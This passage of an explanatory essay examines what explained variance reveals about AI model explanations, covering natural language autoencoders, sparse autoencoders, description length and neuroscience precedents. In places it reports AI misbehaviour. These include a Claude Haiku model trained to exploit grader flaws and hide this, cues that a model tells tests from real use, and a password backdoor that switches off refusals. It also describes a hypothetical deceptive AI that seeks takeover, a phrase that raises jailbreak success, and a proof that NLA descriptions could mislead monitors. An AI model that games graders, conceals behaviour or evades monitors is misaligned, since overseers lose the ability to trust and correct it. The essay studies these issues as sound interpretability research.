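*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a more direct audit that reverses one claim at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. A claim is grounded if the reconstruction depends on it. The paper distinguishes being grounded from being true, because grounded wording can still be false.

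The experiment with false descriptions used one small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's own run on that model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more truthful, but its FVE was only 0.61. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were plausible, as were 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Comparing FVE across models proves little, but ranking these NLAs by FVE would put the most truthful one last.

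### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an internal state, meaning that it says enough to tell the state apart from others. A description can do this without correctly saying what the state does. In their example, one clause says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstruction. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only by as much as the new wording moved the reconstructed activation.

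They contrast reconstruction with intervention, which can refute a claim about what a state does. For instance, when a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can replace its internal "Texas" with "California" and check whether it answers "Sacramento". Reconstruction can't distinguish between "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" if both phrases lead to the same activation, although only the first gives a reader any idea of how the model got to Austin.

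Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result. Take any one-to-one substitution σ on texts, such as swapping the words "harmful" and "harmless" wherever they occur. Let the verbalizer apply σ after writing, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every activation's reconstruction stays the same, so the FVE does too. But a reader of the new descriptions will believe that the model sees harmful requests as harmless. Therefore no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. The proof concerns NLAs that could exist, and Denamganaï notes that the ones training produces might still give true descriptions when they reconstruct well. The experiment with false descriptions is evidence that good reconstruction does not require true descriptions in those NLAs either.

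The argument applies to explained variance in general, as the "rude" and "polite" labels show. It is weaker when the person making the predictions did not help produce the explanation. If a stranger who reads "it refuses harmful requests" can predict refusal on new prompts, the words must have their ordinary meaning. They may still describe something that merely correlates with what the model responds to, and only an intervention can show whether they do.

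### What the descriptions are good for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then check them with other methods. They never treat the FVE as proof that a description is true. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages. So the team looked for training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and found them.

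In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The team also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of a half-finished rhyme and used the resulting difference in activations to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

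NLAs also helped in an audit with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Automated auditors with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, but auditors with SAEs could not do so reliably. The NLA didn't help auditors find significantly more of the model's individual quirks, and it gave no benefit to those who could search only the pretraining data, because searching was enough.

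Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks are least available where people most need them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that mentions of being tested appear in NLA descriptions more often during evaluations than in real use, and less often when the prompts are more realistic. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. This seems right as an objection to the word "belief", though the results still tell an auditor something if the only question is whether a model can distinguish tests from real use.

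For everyday use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several positions in the text. Thematic claims and recurring claims were more often true, which gives both habits some support. But that evidence comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

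A more ambitious approach is to train NLAs to make accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for Qwen3-8B, using a judge to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they added this reward only for 50 rounds at the end of training, checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had injected.

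Supervision throughout training made the descriptions vague. One text announced an event by a Korean language program with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Loyola in Chicago. The constantly supervised NLA gave a safer but less informative description of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked several tests of usefulness during training. All of them improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but two scores fell. One measured whether descriptions named a plausible method for solving a math problem, and the other whether they revealed when a book was written. Descriptions have limited space, so information that helps the reconstructor may leave less room for information that would help an auditor. Other scores, such as one for revealing a secret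 word, kept rising for most of training. It therefore makes sense to use such tests as well as the FVE to decide when to stop training.

Their results also include good evidence that NLAs extract real information. Qwen3-8B guessed an author's age, an author's native language or the period of a book more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. A description can evidently be full of errors and still give a reader information that asking the model would not reveal.

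### Scoring a rival explanation

A researcher can find out how much of an explanation's score depends on its being right by also scoring a false explanation. The false explanation should be the same size, with the same number of kinds, dictionary entries or words, and the researcher should fit it to the same data with as much effort. The researcher then scores both on the same new inputs and reports both scores and the difference between them.

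The false explanation used for comparison should be close to the truth. Sorting the refusal prompts into two random halves explains about 0% of the variance, so scoring higher than that shows only that harm has something to do with refusal. A better comparison is "it refuses requests that mention chemicals". If 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones mention a chemical, whether or not they are stories, this explanation accounts for 52.3% of the variance even though mentioning a chemical has no effect on refusal. "Harmful or not" then scores 29.4 percentage points higher, compared with 81.7 points higher than the random split.

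The rival can also be text that doesn't explain anything. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with, which read the activations at 12 positions, reached about 0.8. The NLA quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, so much of its score may have come from copying.

It is harder to improve on a strong rival explanation, so it helps to divide the gap in scores by the share of variance the rival leaves unexplained. Denamganaï uses a similar correction.

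| Explanation | Its score | Rival | Rival's score | Gap | Gap ÷ rival's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful or not" | 81.7% | "Mentions a chemical" | 52.3% | 29.4 | 62% |
| Trained SAE | 85.2% | Random directions | 57.0% | 28.2 | 66% |
| Trained SAE | 85.2% | Directions near a random start | 78.5% | 6.7 | 31% |
| NLA reading 12 positions | about 80% | Last 12 tokens of the text | 64% | about 16 | about 44% |
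| NLA with usual start | 70% | NLA with false start | 68% | 2 | 6% |

When the gap is small, the score is no reason to believe the explanation, but the explanation may still be true. The ordinary NLA, for example, makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the one with the false start, yet their FVEs barely differ. A large gap over a random rival shows that training found some structure, but not that anyone has labeled it correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three of its baselines alongside any new design and reading the gap on each measure separately, rather than giving a single verdict of pass or fail.

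When the gap in explained variance is too small to be useful, a researcher can test an explanation's claims directly. Denamganaï gave readers an NLA description, along with a true account of a conversation and up to eight altered copies of that account, each with one or two claims changed. The score was how often readers ranked the true account above an altered copy. The true account sometimes stood out from the copies without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured a floor by giving readers the description of a different conversation. A language model given the right description scored only 12% of the way from this floor to a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100% of the way.

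Telling the right conversation from other conversations was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen, so the descriptions identified the conversation without getting its details right. Each description covered one activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may not have contained some of the details. In another of Denamganaï's tests, on whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, the activation did contain the information, since a simple linear classifier could recover it. Readers of the descriptions recovered little of it, and the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

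## Examining what is left unexplained

An explanation can be true, score well and still leave out the behavior that matters most. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a password that makes the chatbot in the refusal example comply fully with requests it would otherwise refuse outright, so the refusal score falls from 100 to 0. An explanation that omits the password has a squared error of 100², or 10,000, on those prompts, which adds only 1 to the mean squared error. Since the total variance is 1,500, the omission leaves less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained.

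The usual checks would miss the password too. A researcher who requires every level to add at least one percentage point would reject a level that covered the password. A random sample of 400 prompts would have about a 4% chance of including the password, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts.

### Why a high score is no guarantee

A thought experiment from AI safety takes this problem to its extreme. A superintelligent AI pretends to be a helpful assistant in every situation except those where it could take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" accounts for 100% of its loss on everything anyone has tested, but running the AI would still be fatal.

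The danger arises because people keep running the original system. If they instead ran the explanation as a program, and it behaved like a helpful assistant on every input, the behavior it left out would be gone. While the original runs, a high explained-variance score protects people only if it covers the inputs that matter. Nobody can list those inputs in advance, so a guarantee would require a complete explanation of the AI's behavior on all possible inputs.

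Defenders of the measure reply that nobody could explain most of a capable model's loss in human terms without learning a great deal about how the model works. They make an exception for tasks such as sorting a list, where people already know a method that gives the right answers and researchers would need something like causal scrubbing to check that the model uses it. They also expect a deceptive model to reason about its deception on a fair share of ordinary inputs, so an explanation that covered 99.9% of the loss and passed causal scrubbing would probably include that reasoning.

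Both sides accept that the share of loss explained can track progress in interpretability and that a high share does not guarantee safety. The defenders admit that the missing 0.1% could be the fatal part, or that the model could contain a backdoor (a planted trigger, like the password) that ordinary training would not have produced. The two sides still disagree about how much a high share should reassure anyone.

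The reply is stronger for loss than for behavior scores. Someone who knows nothing about the network could propose "harmful or not" as an explanation of refusal, and it explains 81.7% of the variance. Even for loss, "most" has to mean nearly all, as the n-gram statistics example showed.

### Small effects that accumulate

The password matters because each case could do great harm. A factor can also matter because a small effect repeats many times. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit, in a single turn at bat, comes from differences in skill. A player's batting average is the share of at bats that end in a hit. Among regular players, it has a mean of about .270 and a standard deviation of about .025. Skill therefore explains:

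.025² ÷ (.270 × .730) = 0.32%

Abelson asked psychology faculty and graduate students at Yale how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat is explained by skill. The median of their 61 guesses was 25%. Skill explains only 1.3% even when the two players compared are a .320 hitter and a .220 hitter.

But skill matters a great deal over a season, because players bat hundreds of times and teams score by combining hits. In an unpublished reply to Abelson, the biostatistician James Hanley calculated that skill explains about 55% of the variance in players' averages over 400 at bats. Hanley thought the original result should surprise nobody, since no one would judge a player by a single at bat, and he advised averaging results before trying to explain them.

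That advice doesn't help with rare events that happen to a person at most once. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a finding that aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11% of the variance. The share is tiny because few people had a heart attack, whether or not they took aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin would still care about that reduction in risk.

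Attacks on a chatbot can accumulate as hits do. Suppose adding a certain phrase to a harmful request raises the chance of full compliance from 1% to 3%. If half of these requests contain the phrase, it explains about 0.5% of the variance in compliance. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once without the phrase and a 95% chance with it. Abelson recommends taking small shares of variance seriously if they are reliably above zero and their effects accumulate in practice, and the phrase meets both conditions.

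### Looking for structure

The two levels of the refusal explanation leave a variance of 75 unexplained. The first step in examining it is to subtract the noise, which accounts for 30. The remaining 45 must come from some property of the prompts.

A researcher can look for that property by subtracting the predicted score from each prompt's average score and trying to predict the differences, called residuals, from anything known about the prompts, such as language, length or topic. If the predictions work on new prompts, the researcher has found a candidate for the next level. If they fail, the residuals may still depend on a variable that nobody recorded.

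Sometimes an explanation contains the right variables but not their combinations. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measured how a model's answers to exam questions changed when researchers steered it with several SAE features at once. The features' separate effects left about 64% of the change unexplained on held-out data. Adding the effects of pairs reduced the unexplained share to 39%.

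Predicting the size of the residuals is also useful. At the level of "harmful or not", the residuals average zero for both harmful and harmless requests, so knowing whether a request is harmful doesn't help predict their values. But their average square is 475 for harmful requests and 75 for harmless ones. A researcher who noticed this would look for the missing distinction among the harmful requests, where it is whether a request involves fiction.

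### What SAEs leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both kinds of test on the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations to predict the errors from the original activations, then tested the regressions on 97,000 other activations. Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

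An SAE receives the whole activation, so any error that a linear regression can predict reflects information that the SAE had and failed to reproduce, not just noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the 15–72% range isn't necessarily the predictable share of the total error, because it averages scores over the activation's dimensions, whose errors vary by different amounts.

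Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the regression predicts, which they call linear, and the rest, which they call nonlinear. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries with the same number of active entries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation variance. In some other layers it fell a little. Larger SAEs also mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this curve fitted the total:

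unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^−0.317

The curve gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 entries and 22% for one of about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and is not a proven limit for every method.

The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than the linear part does. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. But the nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

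Larger dictionaries may also miss features for another reason. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as allocating dictionary entries among features. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best use of N entries is to learn the N most common features, so a larger SAE learns rarer ones. But some features form continuous shapes, such as a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a common shape with more entries instead of learning rarer features.

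Whether this crowds out rare features depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank and how quickly extra entries reduce the loss on a feature. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the share of entries that capture new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. In some of their tests on artificial shapes, extra entries soon stopped reducing the loss, which would leave the remaining entries free for rarer features.

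The size of a remainder is also weak evidence of its effect on behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that took a model's representation of a concept and separated the component selected for its influence on the model's words from the rest. The selected component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The experiment used a proprietary model and didn't test what any particular SAE leaves out. Shi and colleagues found no replication of it.

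### Scoring subgroups

An explanation can have a high overall score and still work badly for one group of inputs. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the explained variance within each group, using that group's own mean and variance. Among harmful requests, the variance in refusal is 475. "Harmful or not" explains none of it, because it predicts 75 for every harmful request. Adding "fiction or not" explains 84.2% of it.

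Neither level explains any of the variance among harmless requests, but that variance is small, so their predictions are typically off by less than nine points. Reports of a subgroup's explained variance should therefore include the typical error in points.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give an example from activations. They trained an SAE for a Qwen model on educational web pages and scored it on four kinds of text. Then, for each specialized kind, they trained a second SAE with 1,024 entries to reconstruct the first SAE's error, and added the two outputs.

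| Text | First SAE | Both SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| General | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |

If 1% of a test set were Russian and the rest general text, with equal variance, the first SAE's overall score would fall only from 71.9% to about 71.6%. The second SAE's gains show that much of what the first one missed had structure. For a Llama model, the first SAE had missed less on Russian, and the gain was much smaller, from 65.7% to 71.3%.

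This method resembles adding a level, since the first SAE is unchanged and the second explains part of what the first leaves unexplained. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates instead raised its score on them to 85.0% but lowered its score on general text to 51.5%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* extends the approach to a longer series of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the one before.

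Another option is to train an SAE on a single subject from the start. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) did this with medical questions and answers. The resulting SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general ones, and the remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable. This fits the idea that much of the linear error comes from specialized features that a general SAE has no room for. However, the medical examples had a uniform format, which may have made them easier to reconstruct than medical text in general.

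Researchers can also use large errors to find subgroups they hadn't thought of. According to *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)*, SAEs often reconstruct activations less accurately on inputs unlike their training data. A cluster of large errors is therefore a reason to read the inputs and ask what they have in common.

### Rare concepts and harm

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary is an inefficient way to capture rare concepts, partly because frequent features dominate the SAE's score. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that an SAE might need a billion entries to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Its method instead starts with a few examples of a subject, retrieves similar passages from a large collection of text, and continues training an existing SAE on those passages. In tests on physics papers, the resulting features covered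 more of the rare words than features from further training on general text.

They also tried a training loss that gives more weight to the worst errors:

tilted loss = (1 ÷ t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

Four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average loss of 2. Their tilted loss is about 3.7 when t is 1 and approaches 5, the worst loss, as t grows. In a small test model, training with a very large t reduced the largest errors but slightly raised the average error. An SAE trained this way may therefore have a lower explained variance but cover rare concepts better.

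Specialized SAEs, trained with the ordinary loss, also helped remove a bias. Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed features related to gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. With general SAEs, accuracy was 88.5% overall but 76.0% in the worst of the four groups. With specialized SAEs, overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 90.2%, but accuracy in the worst group was 88.5%. The advantage nearly vanished when they retrained the classifier after removing the features. Accuracy in the worst group was then 89.0% with general SAEs and 89.5% with specialized ones.

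For an explanation of behavior, a researcher can give each prompt a weight w for how much harm a wrong prediction there could do:

weighted explained variance = 1 − (sum of w × squared error) ÷ (sum of w × squared distance from the weighted mean)

Suppose the password prompts are plain harmful requests and get a weight of 1,000, while all other prompts get a weight of 1. The password prompts then make up about 9% of the total weight. The two-level explanation predicts a refusal score of 95 for them, but their true score is 0. The weighting lowers the explanation's explained variance from 94.9% to about 41%.

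Using weights that depend only on the prompt is equivalent to changing the input distribution, so the increments still add up if the researcher uses the same weights to estimate the mean score of each kind of prompt. Choosing the weights is a judgment about harm, so researchers should publish them and also report the unweighted score.

Weighting can't help if no prompt in the sample contains the password, and if only one does, the weighted score depends heavily on that prompt. A better approach is to write or search for many dangerous prompts and score the explanation on them separately. Researchers may still never think of the right password, so it makes sense to keep comparing predictions with behavior after a company releases the chatbot. If the explanation predicts a refusal score of 95 and the actual score is 0, the error is about 11 times the typical one, and a monitor could flag it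 the first time it happens.

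## Weighing the score against length, understanding and use

A second copy of the chatbot would predict refusals better than any explanation. Averaged over enough runs, its refusal scores would reach the noise ceiling of 98.0%, and it would even comply when it saw the password. But nobody would learn from the copy why the chatbot refuses, because the copy would need explaining too. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, repeats an old remark that the best model of a cat would be another cat, and preferably the same one.

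Explained variance doesn't count against the copy, so the standard needs a second quantity that does. The obvious candidate is length.

### Paying for an explanation in bits

Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length in 1978. Imagine sending a set of refusal scores to someone who has the prompts but not the scores. You first send an explanation, from which the receiver predicts the scores, and then the corrections that turn the predictions into the real scores. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

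total length = bits for the explanation + bits for the errors it leaves

If the errors are roughly normally distributed and the scores are whole numbers, a good code for the corrections needs about this many bits per score:

½ log₂(2πe × mean squared error)

In the refusal example, that comes to 7.3 bits for someone who always predicts the mean, 6.1 with "harmful or not", and 5.2 after adding "fiction or not". Randomness between runs keeps it from falling below 4.5 bits.

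The explanation also takes bits to state. Suppose each word takes 10 bits, enough to pick one word out of about 1,000, and each predicted score takes 7 bits. "Harmful or not" has three words and two predicted scores, so it takes 44 bits. Adding "fiction or not" doubles that. A much longer rule also lists 100 topics, each with a one-word name and a correction to the score, and reduces the unexplained variance from 75 to 50. Assume the copy is a network of 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

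| Explanation | Its length in bits | Explained variance | Total bits, 400 prompts | Total bits, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score only | 7 | 0% | 2,936 | 73,232 |
| "Harmful or not" | 44 | 81.7% | 2,483 | 61,031 |
| Adding "fiction or not" | 88 | 95.0% | 2,153 | 51,703 |
| Adding 100 topics | 1,788 | 96.7% | 3,736 | 50,478 |
| Copy of the chatbot | 128 billion | 98.0% | 128 billion | 128 billion |

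With 400 prompts, the list of topics saves 117 bits of corrections but takes 1,700 bits to state, so the shorter rule gives a much shorter total description. The list saves more bits than it adds only after about 5,800 prompts. BIC, one of the criteria for accepting a further level, is a rough version of the same calculation.

Bits also give later levels more credit than explained variance does. The saving per prompt is:

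bits saved = ½ log₂(1 ÷ (1 − explained variance))

"Harmful or not" explains 81.7% of the variance and saves 1.22 bits per prompt. "Fiction or not" adds only 13.3 percentage points but saves another 0.94 bits. This fits Vaintrob's observation that a model's quality tracks something closer to the logarithm of its loss than to the loss itself.

Description length rules out the copy for any study of ordinary size, but not in principle. The copy saves 0.66 bits per prompt compared with the two-level rule, so it would give the shorter total description after about 194 billion prompts. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many within a year. Description length measures how compactly someone can send the data, not whether a person could read the message.

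Thompson describes a proposal by Lillicrap and Kording that would add such a limit. They argue that any meaningful understanding of a neural network has to compress into something a human can take in, such as a textbook. At 10 bits a word, a 250,000-word textbook has 2.5 million bits, so the copy would fill about 50,000 textbooks.

Length also depends on what the reader already knows. "Harmful" can be sent in 10 bits only because the sender and the receiver agree on what it means, and defining it from scratch could take thousands. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the whole of a short explanation. We can therefore compare the lengths of explanations fairly only when they are written for the same reader in the same vocabulary.

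In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the principle to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. If the dictionary entries are whole memorized digits, each image has a short description, but the dictionary must be enormous. Entries for tiny fragments need only a small dictionary, but it takes many of them to describe each image. Entries for line segments gave the shortest total description, and they are roughly what a person would use to describe a digit.

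### Surprise and proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses a similar sum, which it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its explanations are formal arguments about a network's weights, and only a computer has to be able to follow them. For example, suppose a small circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "yes" for all 256 combinations. If we expected each output to be a coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise. Running the circuit on every input confirms the pattern but doesn't explain it, so all 256 bits remain.

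Now suppose someone notices that the circuit consists of two halves, wired alike, and a final gate that outputs "yes" whenever the halves agree. If each gate could have been any of four types, a gate in one half matching its partner in the other is a 2-bit coincidence. Ten matching pairs add 20 bits, and the type of the final gate adds 2 more. No surprise remains after that, so the total falls from 256 bits to 22.

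The Center also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. Training selects one network out of a vast number of possible ones, and the strength of this selection can be expressed in bits. Once the total surprise is down to about that number of bits, training accounts for the remaining coincidences. The Center hopes that computers could use such explanations to estimate the chance of failures too rare to find by sampling, such as the chatbot's response to the password. But the total surprise depends on what one expected at the start, and someone who expected most circuits to give constant outputs would find much less to explain.

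Compact proofs guarantee that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure, instead of measuring surprise, and the proof should be as short as possible. Take a small network that has to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and nobody needs to understand the network to write it. This is like explaining the chatbot with a copy of it.

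If someone works out that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, the computer can check those two steps separately. Checking that the larger number in each pair gets more attention takes about 4,000 comparisons. But the proof has to use the worst case for everything the computer skips, so it might guarantee only 80% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

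In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small networks trained for this task. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small, patternless errors in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances compound from one step to the next. In a large language model, they could easily reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

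A proof covers every input in the stated range, so its result doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. However, an explanation with a guaranteed average accuracy of 99% could still be wrong about every prompt that contains a particular password, if that password appears in only one prompt in 10,000.

### The visual cortex as a precedent

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what a high explained variance is worth, especially in models of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Their debate is a close precedent for work on AI models. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, machine-learning researchers who study neural networks often reinvent neuroscientists' tools even when they don't set out to borrow them.

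In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field multiplied two fractions to estimate how much of V1's function anyone could account for. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, estimated that experiments had adequately sampled about 40% of the neurons, mainly because electrodes tend to miss the 50–60% that rarely fire. For the neurons studied, models explained at most about 40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Since 40% of 40% is 16%, about 85% of what V1 does was unaccounted for.

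Interpretability papers rarely report anything like the first fraction. An explanation that accounts for 95.0% of the variance in refusal covers only one of a chatbot's thousands of behaviors.

The classic models of V1 are easy to understand. In these models, a neuron adds up the light in one part of its receptive field (the patch of the scene it responds to) and subtracts the light in another part. They predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but do badly on photographs and films, where artificial neural networks do better. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) predicted the responses of 166 neurons in two monkeys from the internal features of a network trained to recognize objects. Features from the fifth of its 16 layers predicted 51.6% of the explainable variance (the variance below the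 noise ceiling). In mice, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, reached 73% with a network trained directly on neural responses, compared with 31% for a model of the classic kind.

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that such gains in accuracy come with a loss of understanding. Chirimuuta borrows a test from physics, by which scientists understand a theory if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the calculation. One example is a device that reads activity in the motor cortex to move a cursor. An early method treats each neuron as a vote for one direction. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the cursor will move down and slightly to the left. A neural network moves the cursor faster and more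 accurately, but even its builders can't estimate the movement without doing the calculation.

Chirimuuta thinks better tools for inspecting networks wouldn't remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the equation a trained network computes, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. Chirimuuta expects the same trade-off wherever a system is complex and nonlinear and researchers want to predict it outside controlled conditions, which describes chatbots well.

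A false model can therefore provide more understanding than a truer one. The early cursor method assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, and people kept using it after experiments had shown that they aren't. "It refuses harmful requests" is similarly false, since the chatbot often goes along with harmful stories.

The work of Du and colleagues is good evidence against a strict trade-off, though. They started with a four-layer network and kept removing parts as long as the accuracy held up.

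| Layers | Explainable variance explained | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61 |
| 2 | 71% | 10 |
| 3 | 73% | 2 |
| 4 | 73% | 0 |

They settled on two layers. The first needed only 16 image filters, which a person can look at directly. They fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron. The second layer of these minimodels had an average of 32 filters for mice and seven for monkeys. The minimodels still explained 71% of the explainable variance in mice and 56% in monkeys.

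Du and colleagues also used the minimodels to study how some V1 neurons respond to a texture, such as bark, whichever piece of it the animal sees. In the minimodels, this ability arose mostly in the last step, where the neuron pools its inputs over an area, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer, as traditionally expected.

So giving up two percentage points of explained variance made the model far easier to study. A weaker form of Chirimuuta's claim still holds, because even a minimodel is harder to reason about than a sum of light and dark. Each minimodel is small, but there were 14,504 of them for the mice, and their second-layer filters didn't fall into any apparent groups, so together they are not yet a short account of V1.

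### Whether successful prediction is understanding

Some neuroscientists deny that an accurate model leaves anything out. Chirimuuta cites a suggestion to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control. Thompson points out that neuroscientists had long accepted explained variance as evidence for hand-built models, so critics of neural network models need to explain why it shouldn't count for those too.

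The best argument for this view is that the alternatives are unreliable. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Many people felt they understood V1 when, by Olshausen and Field's estimate, they could account for about 15% of it. Simplicity doesn't prove that a theory is true either. Thompson cites a comparison between a fixed preference for simple theories and a thermometer stuck at zero, which doesn't measure the temperature even when its reading happens to be right.

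Thompson proposes aiming for true explanations and treating intelligibility as a weighted constraint on the search. Description length has the same form, with the weight fixed so that each added bit of explanation must remove at least one bit of error.

The usual counterexample to equating prediction with understanding comes from astronomy. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to infer the force of gravity on each planet, the law implied by its answers changed with the subset of data they looked at. The essay compares the network to Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years. Newton's law hardly improved those predictions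 at first, but it also covered falling apples and the tides.

The example weakens the opposing view less than it seems to, because Vafa and colleagues exposed the network's failure by testing another kind of prediction, of forces instead of positions. Predictive success may therefore still be the only objective check on a claim to understand something, as long as the tests go beyond the kind of data that the explanation came from. For a refusal explanation, the tests would need to include new kinds of request and interventions inside the network, as well as fresh prompts of the old kind.

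Who makes the predictions also matters. A person who had the copy's 128 billion bits on paper couldn't use them to predict a single refusal. If researchers scored the predictions people made after an hour with an explanation, the copy would fail without any separate penalty for length. Such tests are slow and their results would depend on the readers, but the tests come closer to measuring understanding than explained variance or a count of bits does.

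Chirimuuta would say that successful prediction is not enough, because we can know what to expect without knowing why it happens. Someone could predict perfectly that fiction lowers the refusal score by 40 points without knowing why the chatbot is more lenient with stories. This is a fair point, but asking "why" usually means asking further questions that have testable answers. For instance, if the leniency comes from novels in the training data, a chatbot trained without novels should be stricter.

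### Whether a better score means a more useful explanation

Many people want explanations of AI models for practical tasks such as predicting what a model will do, editing its behavior or auditing it for hidden problems. One could judge explanations by how much they help with these tasks rather than by whether they provide understanding, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction.

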